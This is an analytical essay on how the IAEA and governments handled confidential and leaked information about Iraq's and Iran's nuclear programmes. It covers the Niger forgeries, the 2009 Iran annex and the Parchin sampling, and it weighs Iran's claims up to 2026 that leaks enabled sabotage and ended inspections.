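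There was a good reason to hide these names, since a list of companies willing to sell centrifuge parts would help the next buyer. But publishing the list would also embarrass the companies and the governments that had let them export. Some of those governments were on the Council that had to agree to the cuts. The editors could have reduced the conflict by naming the companies and removing only what each had sold. The list would then have been much less useful to buyers, though it would still have given them some leads.

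Iraq had also edited its declaration, according to *An initial assessment of Iraqs WMD declaration* (2002), a top-secret British paper, now public, by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the government. The committee noted that Iraq had systematically removed the names of individuals that had appeared in its earlier declarations on biological weapons. It also found pages stamped as sensitive UNSCOM documents not to be circulated, and thought Iraq might have obtained them illicitly.

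The IAEA's briefing was more useful to the public than the argument about copies, because it showed where the gaps in Iraq's account were without revealing anything about how to build a bomb. The agency reported that Iraq's account of its nuclear work before 1991 had not changed in substance since 1998. Iraq had supplied no new documents on weapon design or centrifuges, about which the IAEA still had questions. The nuclear volumes also did not mention Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes or the reports that it had tried to import uranium.

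### The Niger papers and the aluminium tubes

Governments that wanted to act against Iraq had already published some of their intelligence. Iraqi interest in foreign uranium was one of the main points in a British government paper in autumn 2002. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reports that President George W. Bush had claimed in two major speeches that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and that Secretary of State Colin Powell had repeated the claim.

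On 27 January 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Council on both claims. He said the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets. He also said the agency did not have enough information on the uranium claim, and he asked governments for more.

The United States gave the IAEA its documents the following month, which described an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The IAEA questioned the governments of Niger and Iraq, and compared the format, contents and signatures of the alleged contract papers with those of genuine letters from various offices of the Niger government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded. His update, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, adds that the IAEA would follow up any further evidence.

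Four days later, the CIA wrote privately in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion. The note also recorded that the United States had expressed concern about the papers' veracity when it handed them over, and had told inspectors that it could not confirm the reports. An American official explained to the press, "We fell for it", according to Democracy Now!'s *US UK relied on forged document*. That may have been true of some officials, but others had doubts before the IAEA started its analysis. The Senate Intelligence Committee described the note in a public report in July 2004, and the CIA released the note itself in 2019.

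The tubes took more work to investigate. Iraq gave the IAEA design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and the agency brought in experts who had manufactured centrifuges. It was unclear why Iraq wanted the tubes made so precisely if they were only for rockets. The IAEA traced the specifications to measurements Iraqi engineers had taken before 1987 from a few imported rockets they wanted to copy. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications.

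ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. But he also reported that many of Iraq's attempts to buy such goods had broken UN sanctions, and that the agency was still investigating magnets that could be used in centrifuges.

Powell replied at the same meeting, according to the United Nations (2003) summary. He said a European country had provided evidence that unguided rockets did not need such precise tubes. He also said that in 1991 the IAEA had been days from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, just before it found one. The summary contains no defence of the Niger papers.

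Powell's point about 1991 deserved an answer, because how reassuring a clean result was depended on how likely inspectors were to find a hidden programme. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had revived its programme. A clean result should lower that estimate to about 44% if inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a revived programme, and to about 17% if they had an 80% chance.

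The IAEA had published enough to show that these inspections were very different from those before 1991, though nobody could calculate the real detection rate. It had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, mostly without notice, and had checked every building that satellite images showed to be new or altered since 1998. Its teams had also driven about 2,000 kilometres with radiation detectors in three weeks. A reader therefore had good reason to assume the higher chance of detection.

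### Did public reporting make a difference?

The report on the Niger papers did not stop the war. Ten days later, ElBaradei said that the United States had advised him to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad (United Nations), and the invasion began that week.

A better report on the nuclear programme probably could not have prevented this. The United States also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, and Blix told the Council that checking the outstanding questions would take months. More importantly, Powell argued that the issue was whether Saddam Hussein had decided to cooperate fully, and a finding that the tubes were for rockets could not show that he had.

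The reporting did give other governments an independent basis for disagreeing. At the 7 March meeting, Germany's foreign minister cited progress on the nuclear issue as a reason to continue inspections, and France, Russia and China also opposed a new resolution authorising force. The Council never passed one, though the IAEA may have had little to do with that, because several of these governments were against the war before ElBaradei spoke.

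The IAEA's clearest achievement was to correct a false claim publicly, with reasons, before the war began. The CIA's note agreeing with the correction was still secret when the war began. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme either.

The correction could have come sooner. Britain published its uranium claim in the autumn, but the IAEA did not get the Niger papers until February. It then took only about a month to expose them. Until it had them, the agency could tell the public only that it lacked the evidence to judge.

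## What was withheld from the public about Iran, and how did it come out?

The IAEA exposed the Niger papers as forgeries quickly because it had the papers and could compare them with genuine letters. It also had more than a thousand pages of documents about alleged weapons work in Iran, but it couldn't give Iran copies, and for years it told the public little about their contents. Outsiders learned much of what they knew from leaks and, in 2018, from an Israeli raid on a warehouse in Tehran.

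### The "secret annex" of 2009

In 2005, a member state told the IAEA about documents that people in Vienna called the "alleged studies". They described projects to make "green salt" (a uranium compound), test high explosives, and redesign the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. Iran said the documents were forgeries.

By September 2009, France, Israel and the United States were claiming that ElBaradei, who was still Director General, was withholding a "secret annex" on the subject. On 17 September the Associated Press reported that it had seen what appeared to be this document. *Nuclear agency says Iran can make bomb* (Jahn, 2009) described two versions, one of 67 pages and a newer one of more than 80, both marked confidential.

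Ten days earlier, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei (2009) had told the Board that it already had all the relevant information the agency had "critically assessed". He called claims to the contrary "politically motivated and totally baseless". In a public statement, the IAEA (2009) added a second condition for information from third parties, which was that the provider must also have agreed to let Iran see it.

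The IAEA could meet those conditions while withholding an 80-page document. They excluded drafts, which hadn't finished the IAEA's checks, and intelligence that a government had refused to share with Iran. A newspaper reader who saw the word "baseless" would have been unlikely to guess that these exclusions existed.

A senior official told Jahn that the document was an "internal and constantly changing" record, which the agency would share with the Board only after reaching final conclusions. That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, and some of the wording Jahn had seen was already out of date. But the official couldn't say when the agency would reach its conclusions. Those conclusions depended on answers Iran was refusing to give, so Iran could delay publication by not cooperating.

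The official confirmed that the excerpts were accurate, but the headline overstated them. The IAEA's experts had written that Iran had "sufficient information" to design and produce a workable bomb. Making one also takes highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA had found Iran producing only the low-enriched kind.

On 2 October, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published longer excerpts in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). They included the experts' view that Iran could not yet fit a nuclear payload to the missile "with any confidence that it would work". The institute cautioned that the text was a working draft by an unknown author, and that the phrase "the Agency assesses" did not mean the IAEA had approved it. Porter (2009) argued in *Leaked Iran Paper Based on Intel that Split IAEA* that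 the excerpts contained suspicions rather than real evidence, and relied on intelligence that had caused serious conflict inside the agency.

The IAEA replied in *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) that it had "no concrete proof" of a weapons programme, past or present. This doesn't contradict the draft, because a judgement about what Iran probably knew can fall well short of proof. But the public heard the two statements from opposing sides, and nobody explained how both could be true.

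The leak also showed how much the IAEA had softened its published reports. According to the draft, Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president and later its supreme leader, endorsed a nuclear weapons programme at a top-level meeting in 1984. The annex to the agency's May 2008 report mentioned only a request for information about a high-level meeting in 1984. Iran denied that Khamenei had supported nuclear weapons, so the IAEA had some reason to be careful.

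The governments that wanted ElBaradei to be blunter gained most from the leak. One of Jahn's sources was an official from an unnamed member state, and the article appeared two weeks before Iran was due to meet the United States and five other powers.

### What the IAEA published in 2011

ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, issued a detailed annex on the subject with his report of 8 November 2011. The Washington Times (2011) described it the same day, while it was still marked "restricted", and the Board released it ten days later. The official version can be compared with the 2009 draft:

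| Subject | Excerpts from the draft, 2009 | IAEA report, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A comprehensive programme that Iran "may still be conducting" | A structured programme until the end of 2003, with some activities that "may still be ongoing" |
| Bomb design | Iran had enough information to design and produce a workable device | Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a device |
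| Missile | The new payload was "quite likely to be nuclear" | Documents linked the missile project to a project for supplying uranium |
| Sources | Several member states and the IAEA's own investigations | More than ten member states, the IAEA's own work, including interviews, and Iran itself |

The IAEA's 2011 conclusions left out the most alarming claim in the draft, that Iran knew enough to produce a bomb. They were still more useful to the public, because the agency explained its reasoning and readers could follow it and disagree. For example, it reported Iran's explanation that it had developed fast-acting detonators for civil and conventional military purposes. The agency accepted that such uses existed, "albeit few", but noted that Iran had not explained its own need for such detonators.

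Publication also made it possible to argue about specific claims. The annex included one member state's information that Iran had conducted large-scale high-explosive tests in the Marivan region. Iran complained in a June 2012 note that it had offered inspectors a visit to Marivan and that the agency had refused. The IAEA circulated the note as *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012).

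The IAEA described its sources as independent, but outsiders still couldn't tell how independent they were. If three governments pass on copies of the same stolen report, the agency has heard from three member states but has only one source. *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also pointed out that the agency's report did not resolve whether Iran's leaders had decided to seek a nuclear weapons capability.

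### Accusations without copies

Iran also complained about secrecy, saying the IAEA was asking it to answer documents it didn't have. In a 2007 work plan, the agency had promised Iran "access to the documentation it has". In early 2008 it showed Iranian officials electronic versions. According to an Iranian statement in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the officials saw the material in a PowerPoint presentation and reviewed it in three days. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that focused on faults in the documents' form and format. Iran said it needed copies to prove that the documents were forged.

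The IAEA did not really dispute this. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, told the Board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran". In his memoir, as quoted by Common Dreams (2012), he recalled asking how he could "accuse a person without revealing the accusations against him?"

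Copies would have mattered because a forgery like the Niger papers is hard to spot from slides shown in a meeting. Porter cites two Israeli authors who interviewed several IAEA officials and wrote that some senior officials had suspected from the start that a Western intelligence agency had fabricated the Iranian documents.

The restrictions also weakened the IAEA's case. In a May 2008 letter, the agency told Iran that it had not given or shown Iran any document establishing the administrative links between the green salt project and the other two. Iran then cited the letter as proof that the allegations did not fit together. But a few weeks after the letter, ElBaradei referred to documents "purportedly showing interconnections" among the three and asked for their release. In 2011 the IAEA reported that it had since seen documents establishing a link.

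Protecting the source is a better reason for keeping the documents from Iran than preventing the spread of bomb-making knowledge, because Iran had written the documents if they were genuine. According to intelligence officials who spoke to the institute that published the 2009 excerpts, an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had given the files to his wife before his arrest, and she had taken them to Turkey. The officials assumed he was dead. If their account is true, withholding copies could no longer have saved him by then, although the files might still have exposed other people or methods.

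Iran could have done more even without copies of the documents. It had already admitted that some of the names, places and organisations in them were real. The IAEA reported in September 2008 that it had asked Iran the month before to say which parts were correct and which were fabricated, and to provide the originals of certain letters and contracts that Iran acknowledged existed. By mid-September Iran had not done so.

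The public needed less detail about the documents than Iran did. A dated list, noting which documents Iran accepted as partly accurate and which the IAEA had seen only as electronic files, would have shown readers a good deal about the strength of the case without revealing anything about how to build a detonator.

### Who took the samples at Parchin?

Parchin is a military site near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosives tests relevant to a bomb. Inspectors had not been there since 2005. In July 2015, as Iran and six world powers concluded the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a separate "Road-map" for settling questions about past weapons work. The published text mentioned a "separate arrangement" for Parchin but did not include its terms.

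On 19 August the Associated Press reported the terms from a draft, and it then published a transcript, Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015). Under the draft, Iran would provide:

- photos and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns"
- seven samples from inside one building and samples from two points outside the Parchin complex

Iran would use its own equipment, built to the IAEA's specifications, along with the agency's containers and seals. The Director General would then visit as a guest of the Iranian government.

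The news agency's reporter had to transcribe the draft because he could not keep a copy. Two anonymous officials said it did not differ from the final agreement. The draft called the country the "Islamic State of Iran", which is not its name. This could be a drafting or transcription error, but it was a reason for some caution.

VOA News' *Document* (2015) carried the headline "IAEA to Let Iran Inspect Own Site". The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20* called the claim that Iran would inspect itself incorrect. It quoted Amano, who was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had handed over inspections to Iran. He said the arrangements were technically sound, but that he was legally obliged not to publish them.

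Both sides were describing the same procedure. The draft required the IAEA to "ensure the technical authenticity" of the work but didn't explain how. Inspectors might stand beside the person taking the swab, watch by camera, or only check the seals afterwards, and a reader's judgement of the procedure should depend heavily on which they did. In September, Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken the swabs, and said that the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. The leak was therefore right that Iranians would take the swabs, but the phrase "Iran inspects itself" wrongly implied that they would also check the results.

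Even a good sampling procedure could not make up for Iran's years of changes to the site. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin*, the IAEA reported on 27 August that these changes had probably undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA said the samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose. Secrecy about the sampling had drawn attention away from the older problem of the cleaned-up site, which the agency had described openly.

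The leak helped American opponents of the nuclear deal, which Congress was then reviewing. Senator Lindsey Graham threatened to cut some funding unless the United States got direct access to the IAEA's agreements with Iran, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. The same article quoted Iran's ambassador as saying his country would not accept "any kind of leakage".

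The IAEA could have avoided much of the confusion by getting Iran's consent in July to a one-page description of who would choose the sampling points, who would watch, and who would analyse the samples. Iran might have refused, since it cared enough about how the arrangement looked at home to insist on calling an inspector's visit a courtesy. But by September, Amano was making much of that information public.

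### Fewer numbers after the nuclear deal

The IAEA's reports became less informative when the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. In November 2011 the agency had counted 54 groups of centrifuges at one plant and given Iran's estimate that it had produced 1,787 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride there in about a year. In its first reports under the deal, the agency confirmed that Iran's stock was below the 300-kilogram limit but did not give the amount. Director General Yukiya Amano explained that the older reports had been based on Security Council resolutions that had since ended. The change also gave Iran some of what it had sought in its 2012 note, which objected to publishing centrifuge numbers and quantities of material.

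Meanwhile, the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, was deciding how to apply it. The deal made the commission's work confidential unless its members decided otherwise. On 1 September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, citing unnamed officials, revealed that the commission had agreed to exemptions before the deal took effect. Some low-enriched uranium in waste would not count towards the 300-kilogram limit, nor would some material enriched to nearly 20% that the commission considered unrecoverable. Iran could also keep using 19 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) that were larger than the deal's standard limit.

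Suppose, to use invented figures, that Iran had 290 kilograms of uranium in its stores and another 20 in exempted waste. The IAEA could truthfully report that Iran was under the 300-kilogram limit, and a reader who had only the published deal would think Iran had less than 300 kilograms in total. A shorter report or a confidential decision alone need not mislead anyone, but together they left readers unable to tell what the IAEA was counting.

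The American government denied that it had secretly loosened the deal. It had a point about the hot cells. The deal allowed larger ones if the commission approved them, so the word "exemption" made a permitted decision sound like a breach. The waste might also have been useless for a bomb, but readers could not judge that because the leak did not give the quantities. The report was useful to opponents of the deal two months before a presidential election, but it also revealed to the public rules that governments had no obvious security reason to hide.

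In December 2016 the parties had the IAEA publish the commission's decisions, which confirmed the main claims. In February 2017 the agency reported that Iran's stock was 101.7 kilograms. Since the governments could publish the decisions within four months of the leak, they could probably have published them in January 2016 and explained why the waste didn't matter. They would still have had to defend the exemptions publicly, but not the decision to hide them.

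### Israel's selection from the archive

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on Iran's nuclear weapons work. On 30 April, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of it on television and said Israel had 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. Iran dismissed the material as fake.

Netanyahu used the documents to argue that Iran had lied and that the nuclear deal was based on that lie. He had a good case that Iran had lied, because it had told the IAEA in 2015 that it had never had a coordinated weapons programme. But most of what he showed concerned work before the end of 2003, and the IAEA had already reported publicly in 2011 that Iran had a structured programme in those years. The agency responded by repeating its 2015 assessment that it had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009. None of the documents Netanyahu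 showed proved that Iran had broken the deal's enrichment limits.

The archive did add to what the IAEA had published. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018), in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, used documents from it to describe how officials decided in mid-2003 to disperse the programme and divide it into covert and overt parts. The IAEA had reported in 2011 that the programme stopped abruptly and that some activities later resumed. FDD (2018), an American think tank critical of the deal, published a monograph the same day as the paper, noting that the agency's investigations "had not fully uncovered" the weapons work. Heinonen had run the agency's safeguards during much of those investigations, so he had a stake in how people judged them.

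Project 110, mentioned in the 2009 draft, and the AMAD Plan, mentioned in the 2011 annex, both appear in the archive. This supports the authenticity of the alleged studies, but would do so more strongly if the archive had come from a neutral source. According to ElBaradei, Israel had been giving the IAEA documents since at least 2009, so a determined sceptic could suspect that the same forger produced both the earlier documents and the archive. However, faking tens of thousands of pages that outside experts would later examine would be a very large job.

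Outsiders could not judge how Israel had selected the material it released. Israel gave material to the IAEA and friendly governments, and let chosen journalists and researchers see some of it. If the archive held a memo ordering scientists to stop work permanently, Netanyahu had no reason to show it, and the public had no way to know it existed. The release served his campaign against the nuclear deal. President Donald Trump left the deal eight days later, though he had been threatening to do so long before the release.

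Israel had good reason not to publish the whole archive, since some of the papers could help another country design a bomb. It could still have published a catalogue with the date, title and subject of every file, and let an outside panel check it against the originals. Readers would then have known what share of the papers dated from after 2003, which bears directly on whether Iran had continued its weapons programme.

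## Have leaks about Iran endangered its facilities or the inspections?

Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse, so the IAEA had no part in that loss. But Iran accuses the agency of letting other secrets reach its enemies, and its accusations have grown steadily more serious over twenty years.

In a September 2005 letter, circulated by the IAEA as INFCIRC/657, Iran asked the agency to consider the country's national security in view of "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". By February 2021, Iran was complaining of actual harm. In a letter circulated as INFCIRC/954, it wrote that disclosures were damaging its industry and threatening its security, though it did not connect them to any particular attack.

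On 8 September 2026 Iran told the Board that past breaches of confidentiality had revealed sensitive information, which someone then "exploited to facilitate acts of sabotage against safeguarded nuclear facilities". Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna published the text as *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), which does not identify the facilities, the documents or the saboteurs.

Iran was much more specific in 2021 about how information gets out. It complained that the Director General's reports were too detailed, that more than 1,000 people could read them on the GovAtom website, and that former IAEA officials broke their duty of confidentiality. It named only one official, Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, and did not say what he had disclosed.

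Iran had sent its latest complaint about former officials on 7 December 2020, three days after a well-documented leak. Citing a confidential IAEA report, Reuters had revealed that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed only an older model there. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote on Twitter that the report was based on a confidential Iranian letter and had appeared in the media before Board members could find it (Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*). He then promised legal action (Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report*, 2020).

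### Did leaks help the attackers?

To prove its claim about sabotage, Iran would have to show that confidential information got out, that the attackers used it, and that they could not have got it elsewhere. Nobody seriously disputes the first point, but Iran has published very little evidence for the other two.

The likely attackers, the United States and Israel, could not have learned anything new from most of the known leaks, because both are member states and already had official access to the reports.

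In April 2021, four months after the leak about Natanz, an explosion cut the power to the underground plant there, and Iran blamed Israel. Whoever planned the explosion needed to know how the power supply worked and how to get a bomb near it. The leaked number of new centrifuges might have made the plant a more attractive target, but it would not have helped the planners learn either of those things.

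A leak would be more dangerous if an insider privately gave a spy agency information that never goes into the reports, such as detailed plant drawings. This is a reasonable worry, given what American technicians did inside UNSCOM. But such a leak wouldn't normally appear in a newspaper, so a long list of newspaper leaks is poor evidence that one happened.

The killings of Iranian scientists are particularly hard to blame on the IAEA. An assassin mainly needs a target's name, home address and route to work. Iran blamed Israel for killing Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in its past weapons work, near Tehran in November 2020. The UN Security Council had already put his name on a public sanctions list in 2007, and Netanyahu had mentioned it on television in 2018. Inspectors would have had little reason to know his route. IAEA questions about a scientist may have helped foreign agencies decide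 who was important, but Iran would need evidence of that in a particular case.

Iran made a different complaint after the sabotage of its centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021. According to Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation criticised the IAEA for failing to condemn the attack, and argued that its silence encouraged more attacks. If he had believed that a leak guided the saboteurs, he would probably have mentioned it. He also said Iran had told the agency that it need not replace the cameras damaged at the site, so the sabotage harmed the inspections whether or not a leak had guided it.

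The incident closest to Iran's accusation took place at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's workplace at the site. The agency reported that the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. It said it returned them on 26 May. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than four weeks later.

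Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and stopped accepting the two inspectors. The agency regretted the mistake but denied any breach of confidentiality. It was judging its own staff, so its denial would be more convincing if someone else had examined the pages. Still, no public evidence shows that anyone copied the pages, and the United States is unlikely to have needed them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters after the raid that a Pentagon officer had been working on Fordow since 2009.

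Leaks are an even weaker explanation for the attacks of 2026. Iran counts 17 waves of US and Israeli strikes on safeguarded sites over the two years (Iran Daily, *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*). Inspectors had not been inside the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025, so the IAEA had little new information about them to leak. Old drawings could still have been useful, but the attackers had already hit those plants once without any known help from the agency.

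Iran's stronger complaint about 2026 concerns what the Director General said openly. On a visit to Washington that March, he said of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan, "It is underground, but we haven't visited it yet," according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Mehr News Agency, in *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal*, wrote that he had referred to locations and coordinates. The quoted remark contains no coordinates, and the IAEA has repeatedly reported that it doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran's anger is still easy to understand, because he was discussing a plant it had declared under safeguards, in the capital of a country that had started bombing it again on 28 February.

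The Iranian government might have better evidence that it can't publish, for example because it came from a spy. But in June 2025 it used stolen documents to try to prove collusion, and those documents can be judged.

### The documents from Israel

On 9 June 2025, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iranian agents had obtained secret Israeli files, some of them about nuclear facilities. It added that Iran's armed forces now had a detailed database of Israeli targets, according to Iran International's *Tehran warns of retaliation against hidden Israeli nuclear sites if attacked*. Iran accuses its enemies of using stolen nuclear secrets to choose targets, and here it was boasting of doing the same.

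An Iranian outlet, IranView24, published a first batch of documents on the night of 12 June. Iranian media used them to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. An Israeli newspaper's description of the batch, republished as JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, covers two items:

- a request from Israel to meet Grossi while he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports
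- emails between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA and a representative of the University of Washington about taking part in a panel

The outlet claimed that the other person in the emails, "Ali", worked for the IAEA, but did not substantiate this. The meeting request referred to "recent developments", which Iranian media took to mean an Iranian missile test.

If both items are genuine, they show Israeli diplomats asking for a meeting and discussing a panel. Grossi chaired the suppliers' group before he became head of the IAEA. Neither item shows an inspector or official giving Israel information about an Iranian site. An Israeli newspaper is hardly neutral, and a later batch could contain stronger evidence. But people who want to prove collusion would normally publish their best evidence first.

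Grossi responded that the stolen material probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA oversees. That might explain why Israeli files would mention the agency, but it doesn't really answer the charge of collusion.

A fuller answer would be awkward because the IAEA does use information from Israel. Iran objected to this on 3 June in a note published as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran claimed that the Director General's latest assessment came entirely from Israeli material, and that Israel was also sabotaging its programme and killing its scientists. If so, the IAEA was relying on a source with a strong interest in the result. But Iran was objecting to the use of information that Israel gave the agency, while the sabotage claim requires information to have gone from the agency to Israel.

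The IAEA's May 2025 report, which Iran was answering, reportedly accused Iran of collecting and analysing confidential agency documents. This is unconfirmed. If true, it supports Iran's argument that the IAEA can't keep its files safe, but it also makes Iran one of the governments that took advantage of this.

### How the inspections stopped

Iran also argues that leaks damage cooperation. It wrote in 2021 that future cooperation "absolutely relies" on the agency's ability to protect confidential information. A reasonable way to test this claim is to look at the reasons both sides gave each time inspections were reduced.

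| Date | What changed | Who decided | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol | Iran | The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, and Europe's failure to make up for it |
| 13 June 2025 | All inspections stopped | The IAEA, with Iran's agreement | Safety during the bombing |
| 2 July 2025 | A new law suspended cooperation | Iran | Its security council first had to find that certain conditions were met |
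| 14 August 2025 | Iran rejected two inspectors | Iran | The pages from Fordow |
| September to November 2025 | Iran allowed some inspections at undamaged sites and refused others | Iran | Cooperation depended on its security council |
| After 28 February 2026 | Inspectors left again | The IAEA | The new attacks |
| November 2026 | Iran ruled out talks on monitoring | Iran | American threats of further attacks |

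Only the rejection of the two inspectors was directly about confidentiality, and Iran had already called such rejections minor. In its June 2025 note, Iran pointed out that it had approved many other inspectors.

The most serious loss was knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from visits, seals and cameras, to confirm that material is still where it was. On the day the bombing started, it estimated that Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for seventeen months.

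In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed facilities. If inspectors regained access, they would have to find the material and measure it again, and some of it could be under rubble. If 20 kilograms were missing, they might not be able to tell whether somebody had taken it or an explosion had scattered it.

Inspections partly resumed in between. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The IAEA then gave notice of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven more at Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed only the one at the Tehran Research Reactor. It later allowed inspections at three more facilities in Tehran. By its own count, Iran had accepted 11 inspections since the end of August.

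In November, the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium "without delay". In a note that Tabnak published in Persian, Iran wrote that the approach of the European governments behind the resolution had inevitably ended the Cairo arrangement. A Reuters story included in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* noted that Iran had typically answered Board resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation.

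In September 2026, Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference that inspectors had done no checks in Iran for more than six months, apart from one at the Bushehr power station in June, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with China, Russia and Niger voting against. bne IntelliNews, in *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), noted that the referral imposed no sanctions itself and that Russia and China could veto new ones. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the referral had no basis. He also correctly said that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, and argued that there was therefore no international consensus.

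The governments that sponsored the resolution blamed Iran's choices, arguing in a statement published by the UK Government that the Board had given Iran extra time for more than a year and that Iran had responded to the June 2026 resolution by refusing all access. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since the referral, though the Associated Press reported that they visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September. In November Iran told the IAEA that it remained committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed, and the agency replied that it could return at short notice.

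### Was it the leaks, the bombing or Iran's own choices?

The bombing explains most of the initial collapse of inspections. Iran had complained about leaks for almost twenty years by 3 June 2025, when it wrote that the IAEA was fully monitoring its uranium enriched to 60%. Inspections continued despite the leaks and stopped on the first day of the air strikes.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, also blamed the attacks. His speech just before the referral, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), does not mention confidentiality, although Iran had raised the sabotage claim with the same Board a day earlier. He said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to carry them out. He relied on the law of treaties, which lets a country suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible or radically changed.

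That argument is fairly strong for a bombed enrichment hall, which may contain unexploded bombs or leaking chemicals. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA thought were undamaged in 2025, because Iran let inspectors into some of them and kept them out of others. It is also hard to reconcile with a law whose stated purpose was to suspend cooperation.

Danger doesn't explain very well which sites inspectors could visit, either. Iran complained that one attack hit a structure only 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet Bushehr is the place inspectors were able to visit in 2026. They more likely got access because Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with the missing uranium.

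Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, goes further and argues that Iran has used the attacks as cover to avoid addressing its older safeguards problems. The argument has some merit because the questions about undeclared uranium long predate the war. But Iran had a real reason to keep inspectors away from some sites while the bombing continued, and it can't be blamed for the IAEA's decision to leave.

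Alvira also discusses how the IAEA's work might have endangered Iran without any leak. A finding of non-compliance doesn't prove that a country is building a bomb, but people can easily read it that way. Israel attacked a day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and Alvira cites reports that Israel used the finding to justify the war. A campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the finding could have affected the timing and the public case for war, but probably not the decision to attack. Confidentiality would not have helped, because the Board's finding was official and public.

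Mistrust over confidentiality probably matters more for getting inspectors back than it did for driving them out. On 13 June 2025 Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved. If Iran had hidden uranium in a new tunnel, it would have to tell the IAEA where the tunnel was and trust everyone who later read the file not to leak the location, and such a leak is much more dangerous for a country that expects more air strikes.

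How much Iran would lose by declaring the location of its uranium depends on what its enemies already know. In June 2026 President Trump repeated that he knew exactly where the uranium was. If that is true, hiding the location from inspectors gives Iran no protection from the United States. But the American government later offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, so its knowledge of the programme is presumably incomplete.

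### Would Iran's proposals help?

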